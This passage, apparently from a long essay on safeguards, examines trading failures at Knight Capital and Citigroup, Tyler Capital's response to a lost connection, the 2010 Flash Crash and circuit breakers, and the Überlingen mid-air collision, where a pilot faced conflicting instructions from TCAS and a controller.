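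The SEC says that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have caught the missed server and prevented the event. This would certainly have been the cheapest remedy, but double-checks are less reliable than they seem in hindsight. Suppose a firm releases code 200 times a year, a technician makes a mistake in one release in 100, and a second technician catches nine mistakes out of ten. One mistake will still get through every five years on average. Most would probably do little harm, but the firm can't know in advance which ones will. A guard that compared outgoing with incoming orders would have stopped the excess orders whether they came from a missed server, a bug or something else.

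Sorting the findings this way makes the two designs look more separate than they were, because Knight's organisation was also responsible for the gaps in its software. When Knight assessed its controls in 2011, staff mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

Knight had another chance to check its systems after a smaller accident that October. One desk kept using data from a weekend test to quote prices when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm restricted the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether other systems could send out wrong orders.

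### Tyler Capital's half hour

Knight had so little organisational protection around its router that its collapse is poor evidence of how well such protection can work. Tyler Capital, the London firm that adopted HRO principles, is a better test. It has about 50 staff and uses machine learning to trade futures, mainly on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Its trading server is in the exchange's data centre in Illinois, and staff in London monitor it over an undersea cable.

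The network provider had laid two cables across the Atlantic, far apart so that a single accident would not cut both, but in February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor cut them both. The server kept trading normally, but the staff could no longer watch its orders closely.

According to Min and Borch, staff then learned from an automatic alert that they had lost the connection, and the head of trading took charge under a procedure the firm had written beforehand. He consulted the firm's engineers, the network provider and the exchange, and switched to a slower monitoring tool that the exchange supplied. He decided this tool was not good enough and used the kill switch. The process took almost 30 minutes. After the connection came back about twelve hours later, staff checked the system and all its orders, and kept a backup network running for another twelve hours.

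Tyler's response was exemplary in most respects. Trading firms routinely use a kill switch when they lose too much money, but Tyler used one only because it could not see well enough what was happening. Everybody at Tyler knew who was in charge, whereas Knight's technicians had no procedure to follow. But if Tyler's software had malfunctioned as badly as Knight's router, half an hour would have been far too long.

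The staff might not have taken that long in an emergency. In this case, they had no losses to stop and good reason to consult people before leaving the market. Min and Borch expect that most firms would react much faster to a critical failure. Knight's staff took 45 minutes to stop one, but they were badly prepared. Neither case shows how quickly well-prepared staff can stop a trading algorithm that is out of control.

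More generally, the study is limited because it examines one willing firm. Tyler's managers saw themselves as leaders in managing risk and agreed to let the researchers name the company. Min and Borch checked what people told them against internal documents and other interviews, and were convinced the commitment was genuine. But they think Tyler had probably gone further than most of its competitors, so other firms may well be slower.

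Software could have made Tyler's decision sooner. For example, the server could cancel all its orders whenever it received no signal from London for ten seconds. But this rule would also interrupt trading during brief network faults, and somebody would have to foresee that the firm might be unable to monitor a system that was otherwise working.

Tyler already relied heavily on built-in safeguards when it hired an American law firm in 2018 to simulate a market disaster and then hold a mock lawsuit. The staff had to relax some of the trading system's controls to make the disaster possible. The lawyers, whom Tyler was paying, judged the existing protections "extremely strong". Tyler still tightened some of its monitoring procedures afterwards.

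### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

In May 2022, Citigroup's London trading business sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake, even though it had many automatic controls and more than one team watching its orders. Two British regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million. They were the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe what happened.

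On the morning of 2 May, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order screen had one box for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so this created a basket of orders worth $444 billion.

The trader then checked a field that normally showed the basket's value. That field needed a price from a data feed, which was unavailable, so the software used −1 as the price. The field displayed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected apart from the minus sign. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value, but the trader did not check them.

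A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Some came from hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, but most came from soft blocks, which a trader can. One soft block was supposed to warn about any basket worth more than $100 million, but its message was at the bottom of the list and did not give the value because of the missing price. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the whole list. A final box then gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

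The orders went to an algorithm set to sell the shares gradually over the day. The original $444 billion ended up as follows.

| What happened | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| They could still trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
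| Shares sold before then | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls stopped 94% of the basket by value, but the remaining $26 billion was still about 450 times what the trader had meant to sell. A European share index fell by about 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the firm had not introduced it in London. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and did not review it again until after the error. Within eleven days of the error, Citigroup had added the block in London and returned the threshold to 5%.

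Firms should not make every block a hard one. The limit on the New York desk was $4 billion, presumably because the desk sometimes had good reason to trade very large baskets. If the London trader had typed an extra zero in the correct box, the basket would have been worth $580 million, and the $4 billion limit would not have stopped it. A basket worth between $100 million and $4 billion would have been stopped as a whole only if somebody had taken a warning seriously.

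Citigroup had reason to know that its traders did not do so. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk had dismissed a similar pop-up, and explained afterwards that traders received it frequently. That year the bank's own auditors reported that nobody was monitoring how traders overrode soft blocks. The bank did not act on this evidence in time.

### Who noticed Citigroup's mistake

The people monitoring the orders did little better. The team responsible was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 8:48, eight minutes before the pop-up appeared. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not pass them on. Its staff were busy phoning colleagues and reading news services to find out why the market was falling. A separate risk team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The risk team e-mailed about the problem 20 minutes after the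 trader had cancelled the orders and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake by chance at 9:07. While checking whether a junior colleague had entered another trade correctly, the trader saw that the desk had a large and growing negative position where it should have had a positive one. Cancelling the orders took several attempts, the last of which worked at 9:10.

The second system was useful because it measured something different, the missing price had not corrupted it, and the trader had a clear idea of what it should show. The algorithm's gradual selling also loosened what Perrow would call the coupling between the mistake and the market. It gave the trader 14 minutes to find and cancel the orders, during which the algorithm sold less than 1% of what it had received.

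A previous failure at Citigroup shows what can happen when people depend on the same software that has failed. In January 2021 staff switched off one of the router's checks because another system already carried it out. Because of a bug, this also switched off the control against duplicate orders. As with Power Peg's counter, nobody noticed that a change to the software had removed a safeguard. In May the router began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single client, and it had generated more than a million by the time staff stopped it. The exchange spotted the problem, but the PRA notes that the bank's monitoring staff did not, because their notifications came from the disabled control.

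### What the rules require

Rules already required both Knight and Citigroup to have controls against mistaken orders. In the United States, the SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers that send orders directly to exchanges and sets requirements for both their software and their managers.

Brokers must have controls that systematically prevent orders from exceeding preset credit or capital limits. The controls must also stop orders with a wildly wrong price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. Brokers must keep a written description of these controls and review the controls at least once a year. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

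Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the disaster. Because of a drafting error that he did not notice, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Eight senior employees had signed statements with a similar error, and all believed that Knight was complying. Correct wording would not have helped, because the reviews behind the certificate had never covered the possibility of a fault in the router. Certification may encourage a chief executive to demand better reviews, but it does not test the software.

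Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule. It paid $12 million, a small fraction of what it had already lost. When the SEC (2013) announced the settlement, Daniel Hawke of the agency said brokers must consider, for each component of their systems, what would happen if it malfunctioned and what "safety nets" would limit the harm.

The European Union is more specific. Its technical standard for algorithmic trading, RTS 6, has applied since 2018 as part of MiFID II. The UK kept the standard after leaving the EU, and the text is available as the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). Several of its requirements match what went wrong in these cases:

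- Automatic limits: software must block orders with an extreme price, value or volume, and limit the number of messages to an exchange. After a strategy has repeated itself a set number of times, the system must switch off until a designated person turns it back on.
- A kill function: the firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unfilled orders immediately.
- Real-time monitoring: both the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk team must watch it. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event.
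- Review of changes: a designated person must review any important change to the live system before it happens.

A limit on repetition would have been especially well suited to Knight's fault. The review of changes resembles the double-check the SEC wanted, but a reviewer might approve the new code without confirming that it had reached every server.

The standard is much more exact about the software than about the people. A firm must be able to cancel its orders immediately, but nobody has to decide to do so within a given time. Tyler's kill switch could satisfy this requirement even if staff took half an hour to press it. Monitoring staff must respond "in a timely manner", which is vague. Regulators could set a deadline in seconds, but that might push staff into stopping a system when a smaller correction would do. The standard instead requires firms to train staff in their emergency arrangements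 and to test those arrangements every year.

### What supervisors have found since

In its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA later checked whether ten firms of various sizes that trade with their own money were meeting the standard. All ten had adequate automatic controls on orders before they reached the market. Many had placed these controls on an internal server, so orders that broke a limit could not leave the firm. They also released new algorithms slowly, starting with small trades that staff examined closely.

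The FCA found more weaknesses in the organisation around the software. At some firms, nobody had clearly defined who was responsible for the controls. Some compliance staff understood the controls poorly, which made it hard for them to challenge the traders. Some firms had no formal written procedure for releasing an algorithm, and others tested their algorithms against too few market conditions. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA's reply to a freedom of information request, adds that the FCA had asked two firms for attestations, which are formal assurances about meeting their obligations.

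This is weak evidence that firms have solved the software problem and now need only better organisation, because the FCA relied largely on the firms' own assessments and supporting documents, along with data requests and meetings. A control can look adequate in documents and fail when several systems interact. Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time, and the PRA criticised it for not testing how orders passed from one to the next. Poor organisation also makes good software less likely to stay good. If nobody is responsible for a limit, the firm may forget to lower it after a crisis, as Citigroup did with its 15% threshold.

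The EU's markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), viewed the automatic controls less favourably. It examined them with national regulators in 2024, following a sudden crash in Nordic markets in 2022. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had built such controls into their trading, but that their practices often differed and were "not always robust". This does not necessarily contradict the FCA, which looked at only ten firms, all specialists in trading on their own account.

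Under ESMA's non-binding guidance on RTS 6, a block is not a hard block if a trader or trading desk can override it. Traders should also be unable to get round it by changing the limit themselves or by splitting a large order into smaller ones. At Citigroup, traders in another part of the business changed a limit on the size of price quotes about 985 times in just over a year without the required approval. They raised it in 31 of these cases.

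ESMA also warns that a firm may adjust an algorithm's AI model many times, with each change too small to require a new test, until the model behaves quite differently from the version the firm tested. An important change usually triggers a review, so a series of small ones may never lead to one. Firms therefore need to watch for the combined effect of small changes, and their compliance staff must understand, at least in general terms, how the algorithms work.

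For soft blocks, ESMA recommends that traders should have to do more than click a button to dismiss a warning, such as entering the details of the order again. Several warnings at once should also alert the monitoring staff. These measures would make it harder to dismiss 711 warnings with one click, but Citigroup's trader might have typed 58 million into the same wrong box again. Having to type out the total value, $196 billion, would have been much more likely to reveal the mistake.

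## Why can safeguards that protect each firm unsettle a market?

A trading firm that is losing money, or that cannot trust its data, is usually safest if it stops trading. However, these firms also buy from and sell to one another. When Tyler Capital withdrew because it could no longer watch its orders properly, other firms could easily take its place. But if most firms withdraw in the same minute, anyone who still has to sell will find hardly any buyers, and prices can collapse.

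Min and Borch call this a paradox, because precautions that make each firm more reliable can make the market less stable. One event can set off many safeguards that all work as designed, so nothing has to malfunction, unlike in a common-cause failure. A regulator who tested each firm separately might find nothing wrong.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Min and Borch's main example is the Flash Crash. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by about 600 points in five minutes, then recovered most of this in the next twenty. *Flying by the seat of their pants* (Baxter and Cartlidge, 2013) puts the temporary loss at about $1 trillion. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, but no news arrived that could explain such a fall.

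The trouble began in Chicago, in the market for E-mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. In *The Five-Second Pause*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes how an investment firm (Waddell & Reed of Kansas City, according to people in the market) began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 pm. The firm wanted to protect itself against further falls in share prices. Its software set its sales at 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Selling in proportion to volume is normally sensible, because a busy market can absorb a large order more easily.

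For the first few minutes, high-frequency trading firms bought what the software was selling. These firms limit their risk by keeping their holdings small, so at about 2:41 they started to sell too, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, although their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The selling software did not distinguish this trading from real demand, so its 9% rule called for selling about 2,400 more contracts in response.

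The fall soon spread from futures to shares. High-speed trading firms generally get share prices directly from each exchange and check them against a slower public feed that combines all the exchanges. If the two disagree, the firm's software stops trading because its prices may be wrong. That afternoon, the New York Stock Exchange's direct feed was only about 0.008 seconds late on average, but its public data for several shares was more than 20 seconds late. The check therefore failed even though the direct prices were nearly up to date, and many firms' systems withdrew automatically.

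*When Finance Meets Physics* (2014) explains that these firms thought it prudent to withdraw because they depend on accurate data and have thin profit margins. For example, a firm that earns one cent a share and buys at a price 50 cents out of date loses the profit on 50 good trades. Other systems withdrew because prices had moved unusually far, and staff watching the screens pressed their own stop buttons. Some told investigators they feared a catastrophe had happened that they had not heard about.

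Some shares soon had almost no genuine offers to buy. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, had posted the one-cent offers only to meet a duty to quote a price and never expected anyone to accept them.

### How stop-loss orders set one another off

A stop-loss order is an instruction to a broker or a program to sell if the price falls to a set level. It can save a single firm from ruin, but the sale also pushes the price down, perhaps far enough to trigger the next firm's order. Nobody can foresee this, because stop-loss orders stay hidden until the price reaches them.

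Suppose a share costs $100 and every 1,000 shares sold lower the price by $1. Five firms hold 1,000 shares each, with stop-loss levels of $98, $96, $94, $92 and $90. An investor sells 2,000 shares, which lowers the price to $98 and triggers the first firm's order. That order lowers the price to $97, which is still above the second firm's level, so the selling stops.

Now suppose that half the buyers have withdrawn, so that every 1,000 shares sold lower the price by $2. The investor's sale takes the price to $96, and two firms sell. Their sales take it to $92, where two more firms sell, and at $88 the last firm sells, leaving the price at $86. The investor and the five firms follow the same rules as before, but the price falls by $14 instead of $3. A withdrawal by buyers can turn harmless stop-loss orders into a cascade, and the cascade gives the remaining buyers a good reason to withdraw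 as well.

### How much did the withdrawals matter?

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the two US regulators that investigated the crash, concluded that the pauses caused by data checks did not play "a dominant role". Min and Borch disagree, partly because of work by the economist Eric Aldrich and his colleagues. They also quote a 2021 book in which MacKenzie says that failed data checks might have led to the widespread shutdown of share-trading systems. MacKenzie adds that, if so, this is a fascinating case of individually prudent behaviour producing collective turmoil.

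The evidence is weaker than this suggests. *The Flash Crash*, a draft paper by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), largely supports the official account that a very large sale hit an unsettled market. It does report a data problem, but a different one from that at the New York Stock Exchange. Brokers who traded shares away from the exchanges had 90 seconds to report each trade. From 2:42:45, reports for the main S&P 500 fund arrived later and later, and nothing marked them as old until the delay reached 90 seconds, at 2:46:18. The public record therefore mixed current prices with old ones for three and a half minutes.

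Aldrich and colleagues counted 878 quarter-second intervals that day in which reported prices for the fund differed by more than 50 cents, and no other day in their sample had more than one. If trading programs detected these discrepancies, they may have withdrawn in response. But heavy trading could also have caused the late reports, and the researchers call their suggestion "preliminary and tenuous".

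Futures had been falling for several minutes before they started to recover at about 2:46, and Accenture's shares reached one cent at 2:49. This order suggests that the data checks in the share market are a poor explanation for how the fall began and a better one for why some shares collapsed afterwards. Min and Borch's paradox does not depend on the data checks alone. A firm that stops trading because prices have moved too far is also taking a sensible precaution, and it also leaves the market with one fewer buyer.

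Aldrich and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much the mix of traders affects the risk of a crash. In their model, ordinary traders place orders at random, while high-frequency traders sell whenever the price has just fallen by two steps. When ordinary traders accounted for 80% of the activity, none of 100 simulated markets crashed. At 50%, 53 crashed, and at 10%, 80 did. Adding a large seller like Waddell & Reed raised the number of crashes to 2, 68 and 92, respectively. The simulation shows that a market can be stable for a long time and then become fragile because some participants have left. It isn't evidence that real high-frequency firms sell when prices fall, because the researchers programmed the simulated ones to do so.

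### Five seconds in Chicago

The fall in futures ended soon after an automatic halt. At 2:45:28, the Chicago exchange's software for detecting cascades of stop-loss orders paused trading for five seconds. According to the exchange's owner, CME Group, futures reopened slightly higher, at 1,056.75, and rose by more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

MacKenzie thinks the pause worked because it gave people time to judge the situation and buy at low prices. It lasted only five seconds, but the traders had already been watching the fall for several minutes. Aldrich and colleagues are less sure. In their records, prices kept drifting down after the pause and turned clearly upwards only about 15 seconds later, when the stream of late trade reports also stopped for a time. They suggest that the pause may have helped only indirectly, by giving firms time to catch up with their reports. Several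 things happened in the same minute, so this one crash is not enough to determine how the pause helped, or whether it did.

Halts on the New York Stock Exchange earlier that afternoon had not helped, probably in part because the same shares trade on many exchanges, so sellers could go elsewhere. Many orders went to Nasdaq, whose systems struggled with the extra volume. The E-mini traded only in Chicago, so a single halt there could stop everybody at once.

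### Limit up-limit down and 24 August 2015

After the Flash Crash, US regulators introduced safeguards for individual shares that apply on every exchange. *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, by the US securities industry trade association SIFMA, explains the current rule, called limit up-limit down. Nobody may trade a share outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If a share has averaged $50 and its band is 5%, it can trade only between $47.50 and $52.50. If the price does not move back inside the band within 15 seconds, trading in the share halts for five minutes. The bands are wider for some shares, and they double near the start and end of the day.

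The rule was severely tested on 24 August 2015, when worries about China's economy sent US shares sharply lower at the opening. In the first 15 minutes, more than 20% of the companies in the S&P 500 hit lows at least 10% below the previous day's close, according to the SEC's finding quoted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The SEC counted 1,278 halts that day. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* reports that more than 80% involved exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and have their own shares traded on an exchange. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* puts the number of these products affected at 327, so each was halted at least three times on average.

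Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by profiting from any gap. If the basket is worth $100 and the fund costs $95, a trader can buy the fund, sell the basket's shares and keep $5, which pushes the fund's price back up. But the trader has to be able to sell the shares, or at least know what they are worth. That morning, nearly half of the shares held by the funds did not start trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, because of the exchange's own safeguards against a disorderly opening, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Traders could no longer rely on selling the baskets, and the prices of many funds fell far below the value of their holdings, which set off the halts.

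The delayed openings cannot explain everything, because a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also swung wildly, although its companies are listed on Nasdaq. Still, the episode extends Min and Borch's paradox from firms to exchanges. Delaying a share's opening until buyers and sellers agree on a price is a reasonable precaution for that share, but it can remove the information that keeps a fund's price steady.

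People in the industry then agreed that the rule needed changing, but not on how to change it. One fund executive wanted fewer halts so that supply and demand could work. The exchanges later coordinated their reopenings, so a halted share now stays halted everywhere until its home exchange reopens it. This makes a few trades elsewhere less likely to set a misleading price.

### Halting the whole market

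Some circuit breakers stop share trading on all exchanges at once. This prevents sellers from moving to another exchange, but it gives them more reason to sell before the halt.

| Brake | What triggers it | Length of the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago futures, 2010 | Signs of a cascade of stop-loss orders | 5 seconds |
| US limit up-limit down | A share's price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | 5 minutes |
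| China, January 2016 | The main index moves 5% | 15 minutes |
| | The main index moves 7% | Rest of the day |
| US market-wide rule | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% | 15 minutes |
| | The S&P 500 falls 20% | Rest of the day |

China's circuit breakers came into force at the start of 2016. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5% and trading stopped for 15 minutes. Within minutes of the restart, the fall reached 7% and the market closed for the day. The same thing happened on 7 January, when the whole session lasted less than half an hour. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening.

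Many commentators blamed a "magnet effect", in which an approaching halt speeds up selling. An investor who would otherwise wait until the afternoon may sell at once for fear of being unable to sell later, and these early sales bring the halt closer. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out this argument in a model in 1994. Using a model published in 2024, Hui Chen and colleagues also found that a circuit breaker can make prices more volatile as they approach the threshold, and so make a halt more likely.

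These models are hard to test on real markets because a price that falls quickly towards a threshold may be responding to bad news, and might have fallen just as quickly without the threshold. In a 2003 study of daily price limits on individual shares in Taiwan, David Cho and colleagues found that prices clearly accelerated towards the upper limit. The evidence for the lower limit was weak, although fear of being trapped should matter most there.

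There were also other reasons for Chinese shares to fall in January 2016, including a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. But the scheme was poorly designed even if the magnet effect was small. Falls of 5% had been fairly common the previous summer, so it was bound to stop trading often. After each stop, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market for the day, which gave investors a strong reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. On 11 January, after regulators had suspended the scheme, the index fell about 5% again but did not reach 7%. That fits the magnet effect, but a single day is weak evidence.

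The American thresholds leave more room. In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the S&P 500 fell 7% on four days (9, 12, 16 and 18 March), and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. The index never reached the 13% threshold, although it closed 12% down on 16 March. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed trading and found little sign of a magnet effect, though the exchanges were partly judging their own rule. The market's fall on 4 April 2025 points the same way. After the United States announced sweeping new tariffs, the S&P 500 fell 6% and closed without reaching the 7% threshold, where a strong magnet effect might have drawn it.

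The pause in Chicago may have brought prices back, but the halts in March 2020 did not. Investors had real reasons to think companies were worth less, so there was no error for a pause to correct. A halt can give buyers time to return after a cascade, but when the news is bad it can at most make the fall more orderly.

### Do flash crashes do lasting harm?

Perhaps none of this matters much if prices recover within half an hour. In *What (If Anything) is Wrong with High-Frequency Trading?*, the philosopher Carl David Mildenberger (2022) argues that it is hard to show that fast trading substantially threatens the financial system, though he accepts that flash crashes could not do their harm without speed. Research that Min and Borch cite found about fourteen small flash crashes on an average US trading day. Most people never notice them, which supports Mildenberger's view.

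Automated trading also has benefits that a badly designed remedy could destroy. MacKenzie notes that the gap between a market maker's buying and selling prices was sometimes as much as 25 cents in the early 1990s and is now often one cent. Most of the research he knew of suggested that automated trading reduces volatility. A rule that prevented one flash crash in a decade but drove market makers away could cost investors more than it saved them.

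A person whose stop-loss order sold at the bottom has still lost money, even if the price is back to normal ten minutes later. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the Flash Crash, but only those at prices more than 60% away from the earlier level, so anyone who had sold at half price had to accept the loss. The crash may also have damaged confidence. Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* cites a brokerage's figure of nearly $57 billion withdrawn from US stock funds between the crash and the end of August. Investors would surely have withdrawn some of that money anyway, given the worries about European debt.

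The quick recovery was also partly luck. The Flash Crash happened more than an hour before the market closed, which left time for buyers to return. If it had happened at 3:58 pm, the day's closing prices, which funds and lenders use to value what investors own, might have been badly wrong.

### Remedies for the market

Markets have more experience with coordinated halts than with any other remedy. The cases suggest that a halt should cover every place where people can trade the same thing, and that its threshold should be well beyond ordinary daily price movements and well apart from the next threshold. Aldrich and colleagues add that exchanges need to know how halts interact with data feeds, since firms may not return to trading if a pause leaves them with unreliable prices.

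Limits on borrowing would weaken the cascades themselves. Suppose a firm owns $100 million of shares, of which it has paid for $10 million itself, and its lender allows it to hold ten times its own money. If prices fall 5%, the firm's own money shrinks to $5 million, so it may hold only $50 million of shares and has to sell $45 million. If it had paid for $50 million itself and could hold only twice its own money, it would have to sell only $5 million. An extreme cascade occurred in October 2025 in cryptocurrency markets, where traders can borrow heavily and there is generally no market-wide halt. After a new American tariff threat against China, exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of traders' positions in about a day, according to the data firm CoinGlass. But Min and Borch point out that recent rules on borrowing have not prevented disruptions that start in technical systems,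 and no lender had forced Waddell & Reed to sell.

Min and Borch are more interested in obliging market makers to keep trading when prices move against them. The New York Stock Exchange's official market makers, called specialists, used to have this duty, and in return they could see orders that other traders could not. The few still working on the trading floor in 2010 reportedly limited some of the turmoil. Modern duties are much weaker. In 2021 the London Stock Exchange required market makers in derivatives to be present for only half of a normal trading day. CME's Amsterdam exchange had the same requirement but waived it in exceptional circumstances such as extreme volatility, when the market most needs them.

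A stronger duty would have to specify the price as well as the hours, since a firm offering to buy Accenture shares for one cent also counted as present. SIFMA reports that the SEC has since required market makers to keep their quotes within a reasonable range of the going price. It is harder to allow for firms with a genuine fault, which must still be able to use their kill switches. Nobody would have wanted Knight Capital to keep trading for the good of the market. A rule could excuse firms whose own systems or data have failed but not those that merely dislike the direction of prices. On 6 May 2010, however, many firms could not tell whether their data was wrong or the market was really collapsing.

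## Who should prevail when software and people disagree?

Trading firms that doubted their data during the Flash Crash could at least stop trading. But if a program and a person give an airliner's pilots opposite instructions, the pilots must choose, perhaps within seconds. Wherever both kinds of safeguard exist, somebody should decide beforehand which takes precedence and make sure everyone involved knows.

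### Two instructions at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided at about 35,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died, 69 of them on the Tupolev. Germany's air accident bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minutes in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system (ACAS in international rules) that works independently of air traffic control. TCAS sends a signal to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude, and it calculates their distance from the time each reply takes. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time left. At this altitude, TCAS warns the pilots of traffic when about 48 seconds remain. At about 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, usually an instruction to climb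 or descend. When the advisories came at Überlingen, the aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots, so they had about 36 seconds left.

If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate over a data link so that one crew gets an advisory to climb and the other to descend. The pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves and should begin within five seconds. That night, a controller in Zurich gave an instruction first. The times below are seconds before the collision.

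1. At 50 seconds, TCAS warned both crews of traffic.
2. At 43 seconds, the controller, who had noticed the conflict late, told the Tupolev to descend quickly.
3. At 36 seconds, TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's pilots were just pushing the nose down.
4. At 33 seconds, a copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.
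5. At 29 seconds, the controller repeated the instruction and the crew acknowledged it.
6. At 13 seconds, the Boeing's crew reported by radio that they were making a TCAS descent. The controller did not hear this because another aircraft was calling on a second frequency.
7. At 8 seconds, TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb faster. It was still descending when the aircraft hit.

Both aircraft lost about 1,100 feet in those 36 seconds. Either instruction alone would probably have prevented the accident. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would have prevented it if TCAS had not reacted. The possible combinations were as follows.

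| | Boeing follows TCAS and descends | Boeing stays level, as the controller expected |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs | They miss | They miss |
| Tupolev obeys the controller and descends | They collide | They miss |

The Boeing's pilots were right to follow their advisory to descend, but it was safe only if the Tupolev did not descend too. TCAS can reverse its advisories when a crew goes the wrong way. To avoid repeated reversals, it does this only if the aircraft are already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended almost level with each other, so they never met this condition.

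A crew that ignores TCAS can put the other aircraft in more danger than a crew without it would. Once the two aircraft's computers have coordinated, an aircraft that does not respond restricts the manoeuvres available to the other, according to training guidance attached to ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter from the UN's aviation agency to its member states.

### What the controller did not know

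The Tupolev's crew trusted a controller who had worse information than their instruments gave them. The controller was alone, handling two workstations with screens set to different scales. A colleague had gone to rest, a night-time habit that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians' work on the radar system had switched off the visual alert for aircraft on conflicting paths, and the controller did not know it was off.

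The technicians had also shut down the main telephone system, and the backup had a fault. The controller spent much of the last five minutes trying to arrange the landing of a delayed Airbus. A controller in Karlsruhe, whose alert had worked, saw the danger more than two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone Zurich. An audible alarm went off in the Zurich control room 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody noticed it.

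The controller saw the Tupolev start to descend, assumed this had solved the problem and went back to the Airbus. Nothing on the screen showed that TCAS had issued any advisories. The BFU blamed the company for leaving one person to do several jobs and for not assessing the risks of the technical work, and did not question the controller's competence.

### Giving TCAS precedence

The rules did not give the Tupolev's crew a clear answer. Their operations manual described following controllers' instructions and keeping a lookout as the most important ways to avoid a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control but also required pilots to follow its advisories. ICAO's procedures left the decision to the pilot.

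A near miss in Japan seventeen months earlier had been a clear warning. According to FlightGlobal, the crew of a Boeing 747 that had permission to descend ignored an advisory to climb, while the crew of a DC-10 followed an advisory to descend. The aircraft came within about 10 metres of each other. The pilots could see each other and swerved in time, which was impossible at Überlingen because it was dark and the aircraft were closing too fast. Japan's report on the near miss came out eleven days after the Überlingen collision.

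ICAO wrote to its members that August, asking them to stress the importance of following TCAS, and amended its *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* in November 2003. Under the new text, pilots must follow an advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless this would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Warnings about a stall, wind shear or the ground take priority over TCAS advisories. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path. The same order of precedence is now law in Britain under the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*.

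Judging by the grid, a rule in favour of the controller would also have worked at Überlingen, as long as both crews had followed it. But the software is preferable at this stage for good reasons. TCAS issues an advisory only when the controllers' attempts to keep aircraft apart have failed or are about to. It also updates its measurements every second, while ground radar updates every 4 to 10 seconds, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. The two aircraft's TCAS computers coordinate directly, whereas a controller has to reach each crew by radio.

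The amended procedures still leave the pilot in command with full authority. The BFU accepted this in principle, but added that the pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". That argument is convincing as long as the other aircraft's transponder works. In 2006 two aircraft collided over Brazil, and all 154 people on one of them died. The other aircraft's transponder had stopped working without its crew noticing, so TCAS gave neither crew an advisory. Pilots should therefore obey an advisory but not treat the absence of one as proof that no aircraft is nearby.

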